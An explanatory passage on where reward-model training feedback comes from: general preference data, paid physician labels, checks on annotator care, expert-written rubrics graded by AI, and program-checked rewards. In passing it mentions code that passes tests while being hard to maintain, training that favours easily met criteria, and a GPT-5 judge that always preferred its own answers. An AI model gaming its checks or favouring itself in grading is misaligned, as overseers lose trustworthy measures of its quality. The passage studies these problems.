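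Developers can often publish general-purpose data, which lets other researchers check it. Jha could compare experts with crowdworkers, and physicians could relabel medical questions, because the original comparisons were public. Hospitals and software companies can rarely share their records as freely.

General-purpose preference data can contain little about a particular domain. Only 7% of the 103,575 prompts that Lyu and colleagues searched were medical. But training on such data can still improve a model. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a reward model based on their English-language comparisons, its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests graded by an AI judge, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

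The best evidence for scale comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and used 26 million of them to train reward models. People verified a small set under a strict protocol, and language models then labelled others using similar verified examples as a guide. After about a million pairs, software selected the rest without human help. The main model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model in the comparison on all seven benchmarks. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average score than the best earlier one, which had 70 billion.

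Quantity alone achieved little. In an early version of the project, 12 million additional unchecked pairs failed to improve on the model trained on the small starting set. Human checking did help, but how much depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
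| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 |

The full protocol required a web search for factual claims and a test run for code. General-purpose annotation improved most when annotators had the specific instructions and ways of checking that a good domain specification would require. The AI assistants made these labels less independent, although annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

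### Paying and monitoring annotators

Expert labels can be cheap. Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for 632 hours of work. The total was $15,173, and each comparison took 5.4 minutes and cost $2.16. In that time, three physicians labelled the pair, and two went over a list of grading criteria at least once. If the total covers all of this work, each physician had about a minute for each step, which is too short to check a medical answer against the literature.

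Checking annotators' work can cost more than the work itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. They compare two ways to estimate η:

P(agrees with an expert) = (1 + cη)/2

P(agrees with their own earlier answer) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

Here *c* is high if the annotator and the expert both have clear preferences and share them, and δ reflects how often even a careful annotator changes their answer. Suppose a company wants to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on 20% of items. If *c* is 0.3, the careful annotator agrees with the expert 65% of the time and the other agrees 62% of the time, so telling them apart reliably takes about 1,600 expert checks. If δ is 0.1, the careful annotator repeats their own answers 95% of the time and the other does so 86% of the time,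 so about 70 repeated items are enough.

This advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent. In the small test with ChatGPT users, people made the same choice again only 68% of the time. If careful annotators were no more consistent, the company would need about 1,100 repeats, which is hardly practical for one person.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then model how a company should base pay on such checks, and find that pay that rises in proportion to measured quality works better than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. With four times as many checks, the company's loss from not directly observing quality falls to about a quarter under proportional pay and to a little under half with the bonus. But the model assumes that annotators either judge carefully or guess at random, so it leaves out an annotator who always picks the longer answer, who would repeat every choice and earn the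 maximum.

Readers of research papers often can't tell how annotators worked. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and made the guidelines available for 34%. They often left out pay too. Reporting was worse when people evaluated models than when they built datasets. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the labels are valid for a new purpose, though missing details don't prove poor practice.

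### Criteria that experts write and an AI applies

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain, and an AI model can then check thousands of answers against the list. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion *j* has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might write four criteria: the answer advises against ibuprofen (weight 1.0), mentions bleeding (0.7), suggests asking about other painkillers (0.7), and has a kind tone (0.3). The short, safe answer meets the first two and scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. The longer, kinder answer, which calls an occasional tablet harmless, scores 0.3/2.7, or 0.11. Unlike a preference pair, the criteria show why the safe answer was preferred.

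OpenAI's HealthBench uses this approach to test models on 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. When they used criteria, the AI judge read the list and gave one overall score instead of applying the formula.

| How they trained the model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
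| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI scored each answer without criteria | 23.9% |
| An AI compared each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by an AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by an AI with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria clearly helped, but physicians didn't have to write them. An AI given a good reference answer wrote criteria that worked about as well. HealthBench favours all three methods that use criteria, because it also grades answers by criteria.

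Lyu and colleagues found similar results with a small model that scored 40.6% on HealthBench before training. Its score rose to 46.9% with training on criteria that GPT-5.1 had drafted from the physicians' preferences, and to 51.0% with training on criteria that physicians had then revised. The revisions seem worthwhile overall, but the model trained on them did slightly worse on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, scoring 81.7 against 85.3 for the model trained on the drafts.

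Experts still disagree when a judgment is broken into yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. They said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.36. Disagreement was much more likely when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. More detailed conversations might therefore help, but only a little, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

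Using an AI to apply the criteria creates further problems. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an AI grader agreed with individual physicians slightly more than other physicians did. But it was more lenient than HealthBench's usual grader on some kinds of criteria and stricter on others, so no single adjustment makes the two graders' scores comparable. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), GPT-5 was the AI judge that agreed least with clinicians, and it preferred its own answers every time. Training can also favour the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), the model improved most on style and format but still failed some criteria about facts.

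### Rewards that a program can check

For a mathematics problem with a known answer or a function with good tests, a developer may not need a rater, because a program can check the answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the reward from such a check is a special case of their formula, with a single criterion. Fatigue and the kindness of an answer don't affect the program's result. But the program checks only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain.

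Pass-or-fail rewards also limit a common training method, in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from differences between the scores. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them fail and it learns nothing from that task. Partial credit helps because one failed attempt can still score higher than another.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria for an AI judge and checked the judge against experts' grades before training. They then added the judge's score to an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.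 With this combined reward, scores differed within 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. Although the method was meant for finance, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that 100 expert grades are enough for financial advice.

### Choosing and combining sources

Developers should use a program to check the quality they care about if a program can do so reliably. General-purpose preference data suits qualities that most people can judge from the text, such as clarity and tone, and subjects where no profession has special authority. Domain-specific feedback is worth its cost when a judgment depends on specialist knowledge or on facts about the case, and when the developer can check at least some of the judgments against outcomes. Expert-written criteria suit fields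 where experts can explain what makes an answer good but have little time to read answers.

Most developers will need several sources of feedback, but pooling the labels can make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues' English-language model scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and their multilingual model scored 82.4%, but a model trained on all the data scored 78.5%. This may be because the English-language model relied much more on response length. Reward models that wrote a critique before scoring performed better with the mixed data, but they need over a hundred times as much computing power for each judgment.

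A developer should therefore record where each label came from. Having experts relabel a sample of the cheaper, general-purpose data in each subject also helps. If the experts agree with the original labels about as often as with one another, those labels are probably good enough for that subject. In medicine, the gap between 70% and 60–64% suggests that they aren't always.

Training separate reward models on general and domain-specific feedback keeps the two kinds of preference separate, but the models' scores aren't on a common scale. Suppose 88% of general raters prefer a kind but dangerous answer about warfarin to a safe one, while 73% of pharmacists prefer the safe one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the dangerous answer leads by about 2 points in the general model, and the safe answer leads by about 1 point in the pharmacist model. If the developer adds the two scores, the dangerous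 answer comes out about 1 point ahead because the general raters agree with one another more.

Making safety a requirement avoids this. Bansal and colleagues similarly multiply the automatic search score by a factor that falls as low as 0.4 if a rewritten query loses the original's meaning. For a dangerous medical answer, the factor should be zero. The developer could reject every answer that fails the pharmacists' criterion on bleeding, then use general raters' preferences to choose among the rest.
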